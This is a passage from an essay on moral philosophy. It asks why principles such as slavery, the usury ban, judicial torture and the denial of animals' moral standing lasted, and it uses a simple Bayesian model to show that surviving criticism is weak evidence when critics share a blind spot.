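This argument removes a reason for believing in male rule, but it does not show that equality would work, and nobody could show that in 1869. That evidence now exists. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, nearly every country has since followed, and the opponents' predictions of ruin look mistaken. Mill himself still accepted part of the traditional division of roles. He thought that a woman who married would generally choose to run the household, as a man chooses a profession.

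His reasoning applies better to women than to the other cases, because people who defended slavery or meat-eating could look at an alternative and still reject it. By 1869 many countries managed without slaves, and communities in India and elsewhere had lived without meat for centuries.

### The argument that animals lack reason

In 1792 Thomas Taylor, a London scholar of Greek philosophy, published a parody of Wollstonecraft called *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He suggested that if her arguments for women were sound, animals must have rights too, a conclusion he meant to be absurd. In 1823 he published an English translation of Porphyry's *On abstinence from animal food*, a third-century work that seriously defends something close to that conclusion.

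Porphyry was mainly answering the Stoics, who held that justice exists only between beings that share reason. Since they also held that animals lack reason, they thought nobody could treat an animal unjustly. A speaker in Plutarch's *De sollertia animalium*, written about a century and a half before Porphyry, explains their argument that if animals had reason, eating them would be a great injustice, but if we stopped using them, we could not live a civilised life, or perhaps live at all. The Stoics concluded that animals must lack reason, since otherwise justice would be impossible.

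That reasoning is backwards, because what people need from animals is not evidence of how animals think. Plutarch's other speaker similarly complains that these philosophers base justice on a claim they have not proved. He also denies that the choice is so stark. He says people can kill dangerous animals, keep guard dogs, and milk and shear their flocks without injustice, and that nobody will die for lack of pâté. He quotes a remark that boys throw stones at frogs for fun, but the frogs really die.

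The Stoics also appealed to nature's purposes. According to Porphyry, Chrysippus taught that the gods made horses to help us in war and pigs to be eaten, and that they gave the pig a soul as a kind of salt for its flesh. Porphyry repeats the sceptic Carneades's reply that everything benefits from reaching its natural end, so if Chrysippus is right, the pig must benefit from being slaughtered. Porphyry adds that if a creature's usefulness to others shows what it was made for, we may have been made to feed crocodiles.

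Augustine kept the Stoic conclusion, writing in *City of God* that the commandment against killing does not protect animals because they lack reason. In an earlier work against the Manichaeans, a sect whose leading members refused to kill animals, he admitted that we can tell from an animal's cries that it dies in pain. He thought this pain put us under no obligation, because we have no community of law with a creature that lacks a rational soul.

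Aquinas argued that God cares for rational creatures for their own sake and for all other creatures for the sake of the rational ones. He thought the Bible's bans on cruelty to animals were meant to keep people from becoming cruel to one another or to protect somebody's property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* groups him with Descartes and Kant, who also gave animals no moral status of their own.

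In Kant's version, which is the best known, rational beings are ends in themselves, and beings without reason are things, which have value only as means. As *A direct Kantian duty to animals* points out, Kant rejected Descartes's view that animals are unconscious machines. But in lectures quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, he says that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not fail in any duty to the dog. The man damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

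Kant argued that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people crueler to each other. This gives a dog some protection, but for an odd reason. Robert Nozick asked why killing animals should make anyone brutal to people if he keeps the difference between them clearly in mind. If a man could torture dogs and then be kinder to his family, Kant's argument would give no reason to object. Most people think torturing a dog wrongs the dog, however it affects the way the torturer treats people.

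Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, objects that if rationality is an end in itself and our animal nature is not, then much of what we do to one another matters only indirectly too. The American Kantian Christine Korsgaard similarly argues that much of what people demand from others, such as not being hurt, comes from needs they share with animals. She thinks Kantians should therefore count those needs in animals as well.

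### Plutarch, Porphyry, Bentham and Singer

The ancient defenders of animals mostly accepted that justice depends on reason and tried to show that animals have some. Plutarch argues that reason comes in degrees, as eyesight does, and that weak reason is still reason. He uses mad dogs as an example, arguing that a dog must have had reason in order to lose it, just as only a creature that can see can go blind.

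Porphyry adds that Greeks who hear Scythians talking hear only noise, but do not conclude that Scythians have no language. He describes a partridge he tamed in Carthage, which answered when he spoke and was silent when he was. Even the Stoics admitted that a dog tracking prey to where three roads meet will rule out two and take the third. But they said that animals only "as it were" remember or feel anger, to which Porphyry replies that they might as well say animals only "as it were" live.

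Some of this evidence was poor. Porphyry believed, for example, that hyenas call people out of their houses by name. But another of his arguments doesn't depend on animals being intelligent. He says that animals can be injured because they feel pain and terror, while plants can't because they feel nothing. Sirkel, in *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals*, asks whether the rationality of animals matters to Porphyry's view of justice. If feeling is enough, he could have conceded that animals lack reason and still argued against eating them.

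Neither Plutarch nor his later readers built his case that way. He seems to have lost confidence in it, and according to *Plutarch on the Question of Justice for Animals*, he retreated from his strong defence of animals late in life.

Jeremy Bentham rejected the premise that moral standing depends on reason in a footnote to a 1789 book. He compared the treatment of animals to that of slaves, and said that the number of a creature's legs was as poor a reason for tormenting it as skin colour was for tormenting a person. He noted that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He concluded that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He still saw nothing wrong with eating meat, since he thought a butcher could give an animal a quicker death than nature would.

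In the 1970s, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer developed Bentham's footnote into a theory. He argued that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. A pig has no interest in voting, so it needs no vote, but its pain counts as much as equally bad pain in a person. Singer popularised the word "speciesism" for giving more weight to the interests of one's own species, a term coined by the British psychologist Richard Ryder. Like Bentham, he thought this preference resembled racism.

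### Human beings who lack reason

Bentham's remark about the baby leads to the most difficult objection to the view that reason decides moral standing. The argument goes as follows:

1. If a being needs reason to have full moral standing, human beings who lack reason do not have it.
2. Newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities reason no better than a dog.
3. They have full moral standing all the same.
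4. So a being does not need reason to have full moral standing.

This does not yet prove anything about the dog. Someone who wants to rank it below the baby can look for another feature that only the baby has. One could also reject the third step and lower the standing of some human beings, which a few philosophers have considered.

Porphyry made a version of the argument, saying that many people live by their senses alone, without intellect or reason, and that some are crueller than wild beasts. He asks how we can owe justice to them and none to the ox that ploughs for us. He seems to have been thinking more of tyrants and murderers than of disabled people, so a Stoic could have answered that a tyrant does reason, but badly.

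Aquinas considered a closer case when he asked whether priests should baptise people who had never had the use of reason. He said they should, because such people have rational souls and only a defect in a bodily organ prevents their use, while animals have no rational soul. He had defended the barren wife in much the same way. This answer is complete for anyone who believes in rational souls. Philosophers who do not believe in them have had to find another way to distinguish these people from animals.

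Some appeal to potential, arguing that a baby matters more than a puppy because the baby will one day reason. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president has no right to command the army. Defenders reply that potential does sometimes matter, since we give music scholarships to children who may become good musicians. But the appeal covers early foetuses, which many people do not want to include, and it leaves out people with permanent disabilities that prevent them from reasoning, as well as babies who will die of a disease before they learn to reason.

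Others say that all human beings have full moral standing, even those who will never reason, because human beings normally do. But belonging to a species depends on things like ancestry and DNA, which do not seem morally important in themselves. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines scientists giving some chimpanzees human intelligence. If these chimpanzees came to outnumber the ordinary ones, chimpanzees would normally reason. By the same argument, each ordinary chimpanzee would then rise in moral standing, although nothing about it had changed.

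A third group says that we have special duties to fellow human beings, as parents do to their own children. But this would give a visiting Martian no reason to spare a human baby, and most people think the baby's standing should matter to the Martian too. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum suggest instead that a baby who copies its mother's smile is already practising, very imperfectly, something that counts as reasoning in an adult, because its mother is raising it to reason. A dog is not learning to do this, however well its owner trains it. Jaworska and Tannenbaum do not claim to have shown that this is enough for full standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing theory fully explains why all these human beings should have a status that most animals lack.

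The difficulty of this argument helps to explain why the two histories diverged. Defenders of women could leave the premise about reason unchallenged, because women could show that they reasoned by writing books, passing examinations and ruling countries. Animals could never pass the same test, so their defenders had to challenge the test itself, starting most obviously with the human beings who fail it. People had known about such human beings since antiquity, but they explained these cases separately and kept the premise.

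### What philosophers now think about eating animals

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers roughly 100 questions, including whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of the 1,764 who responded to that question, who could each choose more than one option.

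| Answer | Share who accepted or leaned towards it |
|---|---|
| Both meat and other animal products are permissible | 48% |
| Animal products are permissible but meat is not | 26% |
| Neither is permissible | 18% |
| Other | 13% |

About 40 per cent chose only an answer that rules out meat. That is a remarkable share for a view Taylor could treat as a joke, but still a minority. The question does not measure moral standing directly, because a philosopher can think that animals count for their own sake and still approve of eating them, as Bentham did. There was much more agreement on consciousness. Of those asked, 89 per cent accepted that cats are conscious and 84 per cent that newborn babies are.

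Philosophers' opinions about eating meat have changed more than their habits. In a survey that Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60 per cent of American ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, and 37 per cent said they had eaten some at their last evening meal. The view is less common among the general public. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 per cent vegan.

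## Do shared assumptions explain why these principles lasted?

Defenders and critics of slavery often argued from the same premises, and so did the two sides in the disputes about sex, women and animals. It is tempting to conclude that these shared assumptions kept the principles alive. But some critics kept quiet out of fear, many defenders had money at stake, and a principle can also last because it is right. Each explanation leads us to expect something different in the historical record:

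- If shared assumptions protected a principle, its critics mostly argued about how to apply it and left the principle itself alone. It then fell soon after people gave up the premise that hid its fault.
- If silencing protected it, there was dissent in private letters, unpublished manuscripts and anonymous pamphlets, and much more of it in print once people could speak safely.
- If interest protected it, the arguments that people now find convincing were in circulation long before anything changed. Change came when the principle stopped paying, or when the people who profited from it lost power.
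- If its defenders saved it by adding exceptions, its wording stayed the same while it covered fewer and fewer cases.
- If it lasted on its merits, it suited the conditions people lived in and lost support when those conditions changed.

Several of the five explanations can be true at once, since a bishop could share his critics' premises and also own slaves. The explanations came from the histories of slavery, sex and moral standing, so those histories are a weak test of them. The medieval ban on usury and the law of judicial torture, which also lasted for centuries, are a better test.

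### The ban on usury

Medieval theologians called any profit on a loan usury, however low the rate. *Development in Moral Doctrine* (Noonan, 1993) says the Church's ban on usury was in force from at least 1150 to 1550. Popes and three general councils taught it, and theologians were unanimous. *Authority, Usury and Contraception* (Noonan, 1966) says Pope Alexander III refused to relax the ban even when an archbishop of Palermo wanted to raise money to ransom captives from the Saracens. A lender who hoped for a profit without asking for one committed "mental usury", a mortal sin.

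Theologians supported the ban on usury with scripture and natural law. In the Latin Bible Jesus says "Lend, hoping nothing thereby", which they read as a command. Their natural-law argument, which Aquinas put best, depends on whether the borrower returns the thing lent or uses it up. Someone who borrows a horse returns the same horse, a little more worn, so the owner may charge for its use. Someone who borrows wine drinks it and returns other wine. Aquinas thought that charging for both the wine and its use would be selling the same thing twice, and that money is like wine because people use it by spending it. As The Josias' *The Sin of Usury* (2017) explains, any just charge on such a loan had to be justified by something other than the loan itself.

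Theologians called these other sources extrinsic titles, and the exceptions grew out of them. One was a loss that the loan caused the lender. The Institute for Human Ecology's *A Thomistic Approach to Usury* gives a modern example. If I lend you the money I had set aside for an early-bird ticket and then have to pay full price, I may charge you the difference. Another was forgone profit, so a merchant who took money out of his business to lend it could ask for what it would have earned there. In 1450 theologians still denied that the risk of not being repaid justified a charge, but according to the economist Joseph Burke, scholastic writers came to recognise risk as a third title.

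Bankers and their advisers also combined contracts. Suppose a widow invests 100 florins in a cloth business as a partner and can expect to make about 10 a year. This is lawful because she shares the risk. She then pays 2 florins a year to insure her capital and sells her uncertain profit of about 8 florins for a guaranteed 5. She now has a safe return of 5 per cent, as if she had lent the money at interest. Church Life Journal's *Revisiting the Catholic Prohibition of Usury* notes that each part of this "triple contract" was permissible on its own. The German theologian Johann Eck defended it at Bologna in 1515, with the support of the Fugger banking family. According to Vismara, Jesuits disputed such questions for about three centuries. Rigorists opposed probabilists, who thought a person could act on a respectable opinion even when the opposite opinion had better support.

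By the seventeenth century, Noonan says, almost every modern credit transaction could fit within the revised rules, though the wording had barely changed. Benedict XIV restated the ban in a 1745 encyclical, but *Is Usury Still a Sin?* in The Distributist Review points out that the encyclical expressly left room for other titles to interest. *Usury Redux* (Joseph Burke, 2020) dates the change in confessors' practice to between 1822 and 1836, when Rome told them to stop troubling penitents who took moderate interest. One can still say that the Church forbids profit on a loan without a just title, but everyone now assumes that the lender has one.

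The history of the ban on usury closely fits the explanation that principles lasted because people added exceptions to them. Self-interest explains why people wanted the exceptions, but not why the ban lasted, because the ban got in the way of some of the richest men in Europe. The Medici built their bank on deposits and loans that theologians condemned. Princes and landowners who borrowed may have liked the ban better. Silencing dissent had some effect. In the early fourteenth century the Council of Vienne ordered that anyone who persistently denied that usury was a sin be punished as a heretic. But merchants in Siena openly told the preacher Bernardino that their city could not exist without usury. He answered that this was blasphemy, since God would not command the impossible. Antoninus, the archbishop of Florence, thought it wrong to trade in shares of the city's debt, but advised preachers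 to avoid the subject.

Shared assumptions also shaped the dispute over usury. In 1450 no theologian denied that "Lend, hoping nothing thereby" was a command, so they argued instead about annuities, foreign exchange and the debts of Florence. In the sixteenth century Domingo de Soto became the first major scholastic to challenge that reading, and Protestants went further. Andrew White's history of the subject, *From Leviticus to Political Economy*, credits much of the change in England to Robert Filmer, the royalist whom Locke later attacked, and quotes the remark that Saint Paul lists seventeen sins together without including usury. By then, however, exceptions to the usury ban already allowed most of what Catholic bankers wanted to do.

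Noonan argues that the ban on profiting from loans lasted because it did good. In a village economy, it protected the poor and steered money into ventures in which the investor shared the risk, and medieval Western Europe escaped the village moneylenders who ruined people in ancient Greece and in twentieth-century China. When Europe became commercial, lending at interest did less harm and more good. This explanation is plausible, but the theologians taught that profit on loans was wrong by nature, everywhere, not just in farming villages. If Noonan is right about why the ban worked, that principle was false even while it was doing some good.

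### Torture and the law of proof

From about 1250 to 1750, courts in continental Europe lawfully tortured suspects to make them confess. Langbein's *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (1978) traces this to an attempt to make convictions certain. In 1215 the Church ended trial by ordeal, in which God was supposed to reveal who was guilty. The jurists who designed a replacement did not want a man's life to depend on a human judge's opinion. They ruled that a court could convict someone of a serious crime only if two unimpeachable eyewitnesses had seen it or if he confessed.

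Circumstantial evidence was not enough to convict. If neighbours saw a man running from a murdered man's house, and officers found the bloody dagger and the stolen goods on him, the court still could not convict him unless he confessed, because nobody had seen the blow. Few murderers kill in front of two good witnesses, so courts began to force confessions.

The law of torture developed to regulate this. A judge could order torture only if he had a "half proof", which meant one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. In Langbein's example, the dagger and the stolen goods each count as a quarter proof, so together they are enough to send the man to the torture chamber. The examiner was supposed to get details that only the culprit could know, such as where he had buried the weapon, without asking leading questions, and then send someone to check. The suspect also had to repeat his confession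 a day or so later, free from torture. If he took it back, the court could torture him again.

Critics saw the problems with judicial torture long before it was abolished. The Roman jurist Ulpian, whom medieval lawyers read in Justinian's *Digest*, had warned that some people can bear any pain and others will say anything to stop it. Augustine saw that a judge may torture an innocent man to death in trying to find out whether he is innocent, but concluded that a wise judge must use torture anyway because society needs judges. Montaigne wrote in 1580 that torture tests endurance more than truth. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, anonymously published an attack on witch trials. Beccaria and Voltaire usually get the credit for ending torture, but Langbein considers them latecomers to a critical literature nearly as old as the law of torture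 itself.

Langbein argues in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) that the rule about two eyewitnesses left the courts with no tolerable alternative to torture. This changed once they had new punishments, such as forced labour in galleys and workhouses, which they could impose on strong circumstantial evidence without a confession. Judges needed torture less and used it less, and rulers then abolished it, beginning with Prussia in 1740. Langbein calls the usual story, in which Enlightenment writers shamed Europe out of torture, a "fairy tale".

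Other legal historians have weakened his account by finding that medieval jurists were already working out more flexible rules of proof. Some judges may therefore have had a way round the problem long before they stopped torturing people. English juries also convicted people on circumstantial evidence all along, but Continental jurists could not adopt this alternative because they refused to hang anyone on the basis of an opinion.

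The defenders and many of the critics of torture therefore did share an assumption, that nobody should be executed on the basis of a judge's inference. This assumption ruled out the remedy for the fault in torture, but it didn't hide the fault. The Greeks were in a similar position over slavery, according to Bernard Williams.

Judicial torture is also awkward for the view that these principles lasted on merit. It disappeared when circumstances changed, as it would have whether it was a sound rule for those circumstances or one that people kept only because they saw no way to manage without it. We can't tell from the timing alone which kind of rule it was.

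### Slavery, sex, women and animals

The table applies the same five predictions to the main cases. "Mixed" means that the record contains substantial evidence on both sides.

| What we would expect | Slavery | Sex closed to procreation | Men's rule over women | Animals' lack of standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assumptions: critics dispute applications, and the principle falls once the premise goes | Mixed. Most critics disputed titles, but Gregory and Bodin attacked ownership itself, and the trade grew after Montesquieu | Mixed. Most reformers disputed only the punishment, but Finnis and George kept the conclusion without Aquinas's premise | Mixed. Astell and Wollstonecraft accepted much of the traditional division of roles; Poulain accepted far less | Mixed. Ancient critics argued about whether animals reason, but Bentham dropped that test in 1789 and most people still eat meat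 |
| Silencing: private dissent | Mixed. The crown punished the friars in Havana, but nobody punished Bodin | Yes. Cannon fled abroad and Bentham never published | Mostly no. The main critics published | No. Porphyry and Bentham both published |
| Interest: arguments known long before change | Yes. Bodin wrote two centuries before the British campaign | Mixed. Most of the objections were old, but few people profited from the ban | Yes. Poulain wrote in 1673, and women first voted in a national election in 1893 | Yes. Porphyry's arguments are seventeen centuries old |
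| Added exceptions: the principle shrinks while its wording stays | Mixed. Locke's theory covered very few slaves, but owners ignored the limits | Yes, within Catholic teaching, which came to allow intercourse timed to avoid conception | Mixed. Defenders allowed for exceptional women but kept the rule | Mostly no. Kant condemned cruelty without giving animals any standing |
| Merit: the principle falls when circumstances change | Mostly no. Slavery still paid in the sugar islands when Parliament acted | Mixed. Contraception spread as families shrank, which does not show that the ban had been right | Mixed. Work changed, but nobody had tried equality earlier | Mixed. Many people can now do without meat easily, and few do |

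The silencing of critics explains much about why principles about sex lasted, but little about the other cases. Self-interest is the best explanation overall. It predicts that people knew of arguments against a principle long before rejecting it, but this is weak evidence because such arguments turn up in almost any long dispute. People may also have known an argument for centuries and sincerely thought it was bad.

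The result for shared assumptions is mixed in every column, mainly because the principles often outlived the premises that supported them. Noonan gives an example from Catholic teaching on slavery. In 1841, almost a century after Montesquieu, the American bishop Francis Kenrick taught that owning slaves was no sin against nature if the owner treated them humanely. He added that even if traders had brought Africans to America unjustly, the passage of time had given valid title to those who inherited them. The Holy Office ruled in 1866 that buying and selling slaves was not contrary to natural law. No pope attacked slavery itself until Leo XIII in 1890, by which time even Brazil had abolished it.

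Defenders of the shared-assumptions explanation can reply that Rome had not yet given up the premise. That may be true, but they could say the same about any principle that persists after being refuted, which makes the explanation hard to test.

### Can one always find a shared assumption afterwards?

A serious objection, and the main one, to explaining the survival of these principles by shared assumptions is that such explanations are easy to find in hindsight. People need some shared premises to argue at all, so once a principle has been rejected, a historian can pick a shared premise that now seems false and say that it kept both sides from seeing the error.

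Noonan's account shows how easily this can happen. He finds that each time the Church changed its moral teaching, it replaced one principle with another that Christians already had. On slavery, it replaced the captor's right with Paul's remark that in Christ there is neither slave nor free. But that verse was already in the Bible when the French bishop Bossuet wrote, in the late seventeenth century, that to condemn slavery would be to condemn the Holy Spirit, who through Paul orders slaves to stay as they are. If slavery had lasted, a historian could have used Bossuet's verse to explain its success just as easily. First Things' *Development or Reversal?*, a review of one of Noonan's later books, summarizes his thesis as the claim that social change lets Christians overcome an earlier blindness. This could well be right, but nobody can use it to identify their own blindness in advance.

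In 1966 Noonan used the past as a guide to the future. He argued that the ban on usury had at least as much authority behind it in 1450 as the ban on contraception had in his own day, and that the Church was free to revise the ban on contraception as it had revised the one on usury. Two years later Paul VI refused to change it. So far, then, the history of usury has been no guide to what the Church would do about contraception, though Noonan had not said that a revision was certain, and a later pope could still make one.

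People can also dispute how to apply a sound principle without questioning the principle itself, which is the pattern that shared assumptions are supposed to explain. They have argued for centuries about killing in self-defence, in war and at the request of the dying, while nearly all of them assumed that it is wrong to murder an innocent person for his money. The natural lawyers argued about slavery in the same way, so this pattern is not by itself a sign of error.

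Historians can test this explanation if they choose the shared premise before considering who was right. They can take it from texts of the period in which both sides state it or plainly rely on it. The premise that someone who may kill a captive may also enslave him meets this standard, since Grotius and Locke both relied on it. The premise that Africans are not human is common in modern explanations of slavery but meets the standard much less well, since Thornwell rejected it and Douglass showed that it contradicted the slaveholders' own laws.

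The next step is to see whether people who lacked the premise, for reasons unrelated to the principle, noticed the fault more often than others did. Bodin denied that sparing a captive gives anyone a right to him, but he did so while attacking slavery, so his case proves little. Poulain is a better case because he took his premise about the mind from Descartes, who had not been writing about women.

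Bentham provides the best test, because he judged rules by the harm they prevented and not by nature's purposes. He criticized slavery, the punishment of sex between men and the treatment of animals, and in his *Defence of Usury* (1787) he attacked legal limits on interest. This is roughly what we would expect if shared assumptions explain why these principles lasted. But in manuscripts from the late 1770s he also defended torture in a few narrow cases, at a time when much of Europe was giving it up, so lacking his contemporaries' assumptions did not keep him from making other mistakes.

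People who accepted the premise but still saw what was wrong with the principle are evidence against this explanation, and the history of torture includes many of them. If a false premise explains why a principle lasted, people should also have begun to doubt the premise before they rejected the principle. The order was often reversed when women were admitted to the professions, since many men stopped believing that women could not practise law or medicine only after they had watched them do it.

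Shared assumptions explain why criticism was so narrow better than they explain why the principles lasted so long. They account for the many careful books on whether a captive's child is a slave, and for the long ancient argument over whether dogs can reason. They don't explain as well why people kept accepting these principles for generations after someone had published the right objection.

### Burke, Hayek and unstated knowledge

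Many conservatives would object to this approach because a principle's survival may be a reason to accept it rather than a puzzle to explain. Edmund Burke made the classic case in his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". In his view, a wise person looks for the wisdom in an old prejudice before considering discarding it.

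In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that rules can come to contain such wisdom without anyone designing them to. People try out many rules, groups with better rules prosper, and others copy them. The rules that survive reflect more experience than any one person could have, and the people who follow them usually can't say why they work. Anyone who drops every rule for which they hear no reason will therefore lose much of this knowledge.

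For example, people in Mexico and Central America had long boiled their maize with lime or ash. Europeans adopted maize but skipped this step, which seemed pointless, and in parts of Italy and Spain the poor who lived on maize developed pellagra, a disease that can kill. Nobody knew until the twentieth century that the lime releases a vitamin that prevents pellagra. A Mexican cook who could only say that her mother did it that way was right to keep doing it, even if critics saw no reason for it.

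The ban on usury gives Burke and Hayek some support. Critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries thought it was stupid, and White treated its defeat as a victory of reason over theology. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that he had grown up believing this too, but had come to see the medieval discussions as an honest attempt to hold interest rates down while keeping investment attractive. If Noonan is right about the villages, the ban also protected poor borrowers in a way that Aquinas did not mention in his argument about wine. The theologians loosened the ban slowly, one contract at a time, which is how Burke thought people should reform an old institution.

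Slavery is the strongest evidence against Burke and Hayek's view. Hayek's process selects rules that help a group prosper, but a group can prosper at the expense of people within it, as Rome did for centuries. The law of slavery drew almost entirely on the experience of owners, lawyers and priests, and very little on what slaves knew. Torture raises a different problem. Burke advises looking for the hidden wisdom in an old practice, but the lawyers who ran the system already knew its purpose and its defects, and had written both down.

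Burke himself opposed some long-standing practices. Around 1780 he drew up a plan to regulate the slave trade and prepare for the end of slavery. In the same year he protested in Parliament after a crowd killed a man whom a court had put in the pillory for attempted sodomy. He objected only to the punishment, however, and called the crime detestable. Hayek said that a moral tradition improves most when people keep its rules voluntarily, because a few can then break them, put up with the disapproval, and let others see the results.

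That condition separates the cases quite well. The Medici and their depositors took interest openly in Florence for decades, so their neighbours could judge whether it made the city worse. But two men who lived together as a couple in London in 1750 risked being hanged, and a slave who ran away in Havana could expect his owner to send men with dogs after him.

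## How much evidence does surviving criticism give?

A moral principle's survival supports it only as far as critics would probably have overturned it if it were false. A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that nothing is burning, but not if its battery is flat. The threat of hanging is enough to explain why hardly anyone in eighteenth-century London publicly defended sex between men, whether or not the principle against it was true.

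### Twenty critics and a blind spot

A simple model puts rough numbers on this. Suppose that a principle is false and that n critics examine it. Let b be the chance that a shared blind spot hides the flaw from all of them. If there is no such blind spot, let d be each critic's chance of finding the flaw and convincing the others, and suppose that the critics work independently. Each critic then fails with probability 1 − d, and all of them fail with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. So the false principle survives with probability

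b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ

Strictly speaking, a shared blind spot is a flaw that nobody in the group can see. But b can cover anything that protects a false principle from all its critics at once, such as everyone being afraid to speak or having money at stake, because the result is the same. Gregory of Nyssa found a flaw in slavery but convinced hardly anyone, so he counts here as a critic who failed.

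Suppose that true principles always survive criticism, and that before hearing from any critics we think the principle is as likely to be true as false. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, our confidence in the principle if it survives should be 1 / (1 + p), where p is the probability that a false principle survives.

If twenty critics each have a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a false principle, and b is zero, the false principle has only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all. A principle's survival then raises our confidence in it from 0.5 to about 0.99. If b is 0.3, that chance is about 31 per cent, and our confidence rises only to 0.76. The table gives the results for other values.

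| Number of critics (d = 0.2) | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

However many critics there are, our confidence cannot rise above 1/(1 + b). When b is 0.3, going from twenty critics to an unlimited number raises our confidence only from 0.76 to 0.77. Cleverer critics don't raise the limit, because it doesn't depend on d. Survival can make us 95 per cent confident in a principle only if b is about 5 per cent or less.

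Critics with different blind spots help much more. Suppose two groups of critics, each unlimited in size, have independent 30 per cent chances of a blind spot. Both groups will miss the flaw only 9 per cent of the time, so our confidence can reach 0.92. Even dividing the original twenty critics into two independent groups of ten would give 0.88, more than a single group of any size could.

But independent groups are hard to find. If the second group shares the first group's blind spot four times out of five, the figure for two unlimited groups drops from 0.92 to 0.81. Jurists in Rome, Baghdad and imperial China all accepted some form of slavery, so consulting a second civilisation would have done little to expose the error. It would have helped more on the treatment of animals, since many Indian thinkers condemned killing them for food. Likewise, a second AI model that tends to make the same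 mistakes as the first would add little evidence.

The result also depends on how plausible the principle was to begin with. If someone initially gives it a 10 per cent chance of being true and twenty critics then fail to refute it, they should raise that to 91 per cent if b is zero, but only to 27 per cent if b is 0.3. Nobody knows the real values of b and d for any moral principle, so these figures only illustrate how the model works.

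### Jurors who share the same evidence

Condorcet proved a more optimistic result in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, find this near-certainty hard to believe. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors doesn't help, because the same hair misleads all of them.

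In one model of jury voting, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, who can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading. So the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that.

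Dietrich and List also work out how confident we can be that a defendant is guilty after a very large jury unanimously convicts him. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and the evidence always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, our confidence approaches a limit of 1/(1 + m) as the jury grows, where m is the chance that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is innocent. The first model has the same limit, with a blind spot in place of misleading evidence. If m is too high, even ten million jurors cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

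Earlier theorists had allowed for jurors who follow an opinion leader. In their models, such juries need more members, but a large enough one is still almost certain to be right if its votes are not too closely correlated. Shared evidence is a bigger problem. For moral principles, this suggests that scholars who copied Aristotle were less of a problem than the judgements and texts that all sides relied on. It also helps explain how very able people could defend slavery, since someone who reasons perfectly from misleading evidence will still reach the wrong answer.

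The comparison with juries is limited because moral critics can sometimes add to their shared evidence and so make it less misleading. Courts forbid jurors to look for evidence of their own, but Sepúlveda was free to ask Mexicans what they thought of his theory.

### What if true principles can fall too?

So far the model assumes that a true principle always survives. Suppose each critic has a 2 per cent chance of making a mistaken objection that persuades everyone to drop a true principle. Suppose also that blind spots protect true principles as often as false ones, since people who never question a principle cannot reject it by mistake. With b at 0.3 and twenty critics, our confidence in a principle that survives falls from 0.76 to 0.71. Rejection also becomes weaker evidence that a principle is false, because about a quarter of rejected principles would be true.

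Beyond a certain point, more critics make survival weaker evidence. Our confidence peaks at about 0.72 with sixteen critics and falls to 0.57 with a hundred. If a hundred critics had really questioned a true principle, it would probably have been rejected by mistake. If it survived, the most likely explanation is that something kept them all from questioning it, in which case their silence is no evidence either way.

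In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) find the same pattern in police line-ups. They use experiments in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52 per cent of the time when he was present, and estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time. They suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so witnesses choose the suspect 90 per cent of the time whether he is guilty or not. If every witness picks the suspect, the probability of his guilt starts to fall after three witnesses and never reaches 95 per cent. Witnesses who are right only about half the time are unlikely to keep agreeing, so a long run of agreement suggests that the line-up was biased.

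According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, followed a similar rule. If all the judges, usually twenty-three in a capital case, voted to convict a defendant, they had to acquit him. Gunn and colleagues calculate that this rule would have substantially reduced the risk of convicting an innocent person.

The paper also gives an example with the same form as the formula for a false principle's survival. Computers can test whether a large number is prime by repeating a check that catches a non-prime at least three times in four. After k repetitions, the chance of missing it every time should be at most (1/4)ᵏ. But if a cosmic ray has altered the program so that it accepts every number as prime, more repetitions won't help. The chance of this happening in a month is less than one in a trillion, but that is still more than a trillion trillion times the error rate designers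 aim for.

Unanimity makes a moral belief suspect only when the question is hard enough for honest people to get wrong sometimes. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and there is nothing suspicious about that. Slavery seems to have been a harder question. People argued about almost everything around it, yet in the nearly twelve hundred years between Gregory and Bodin very few learned Europeans attacked the ownership of people itself, and that lack of dissent should have worried its defenders.

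### Objections nobody has thought of

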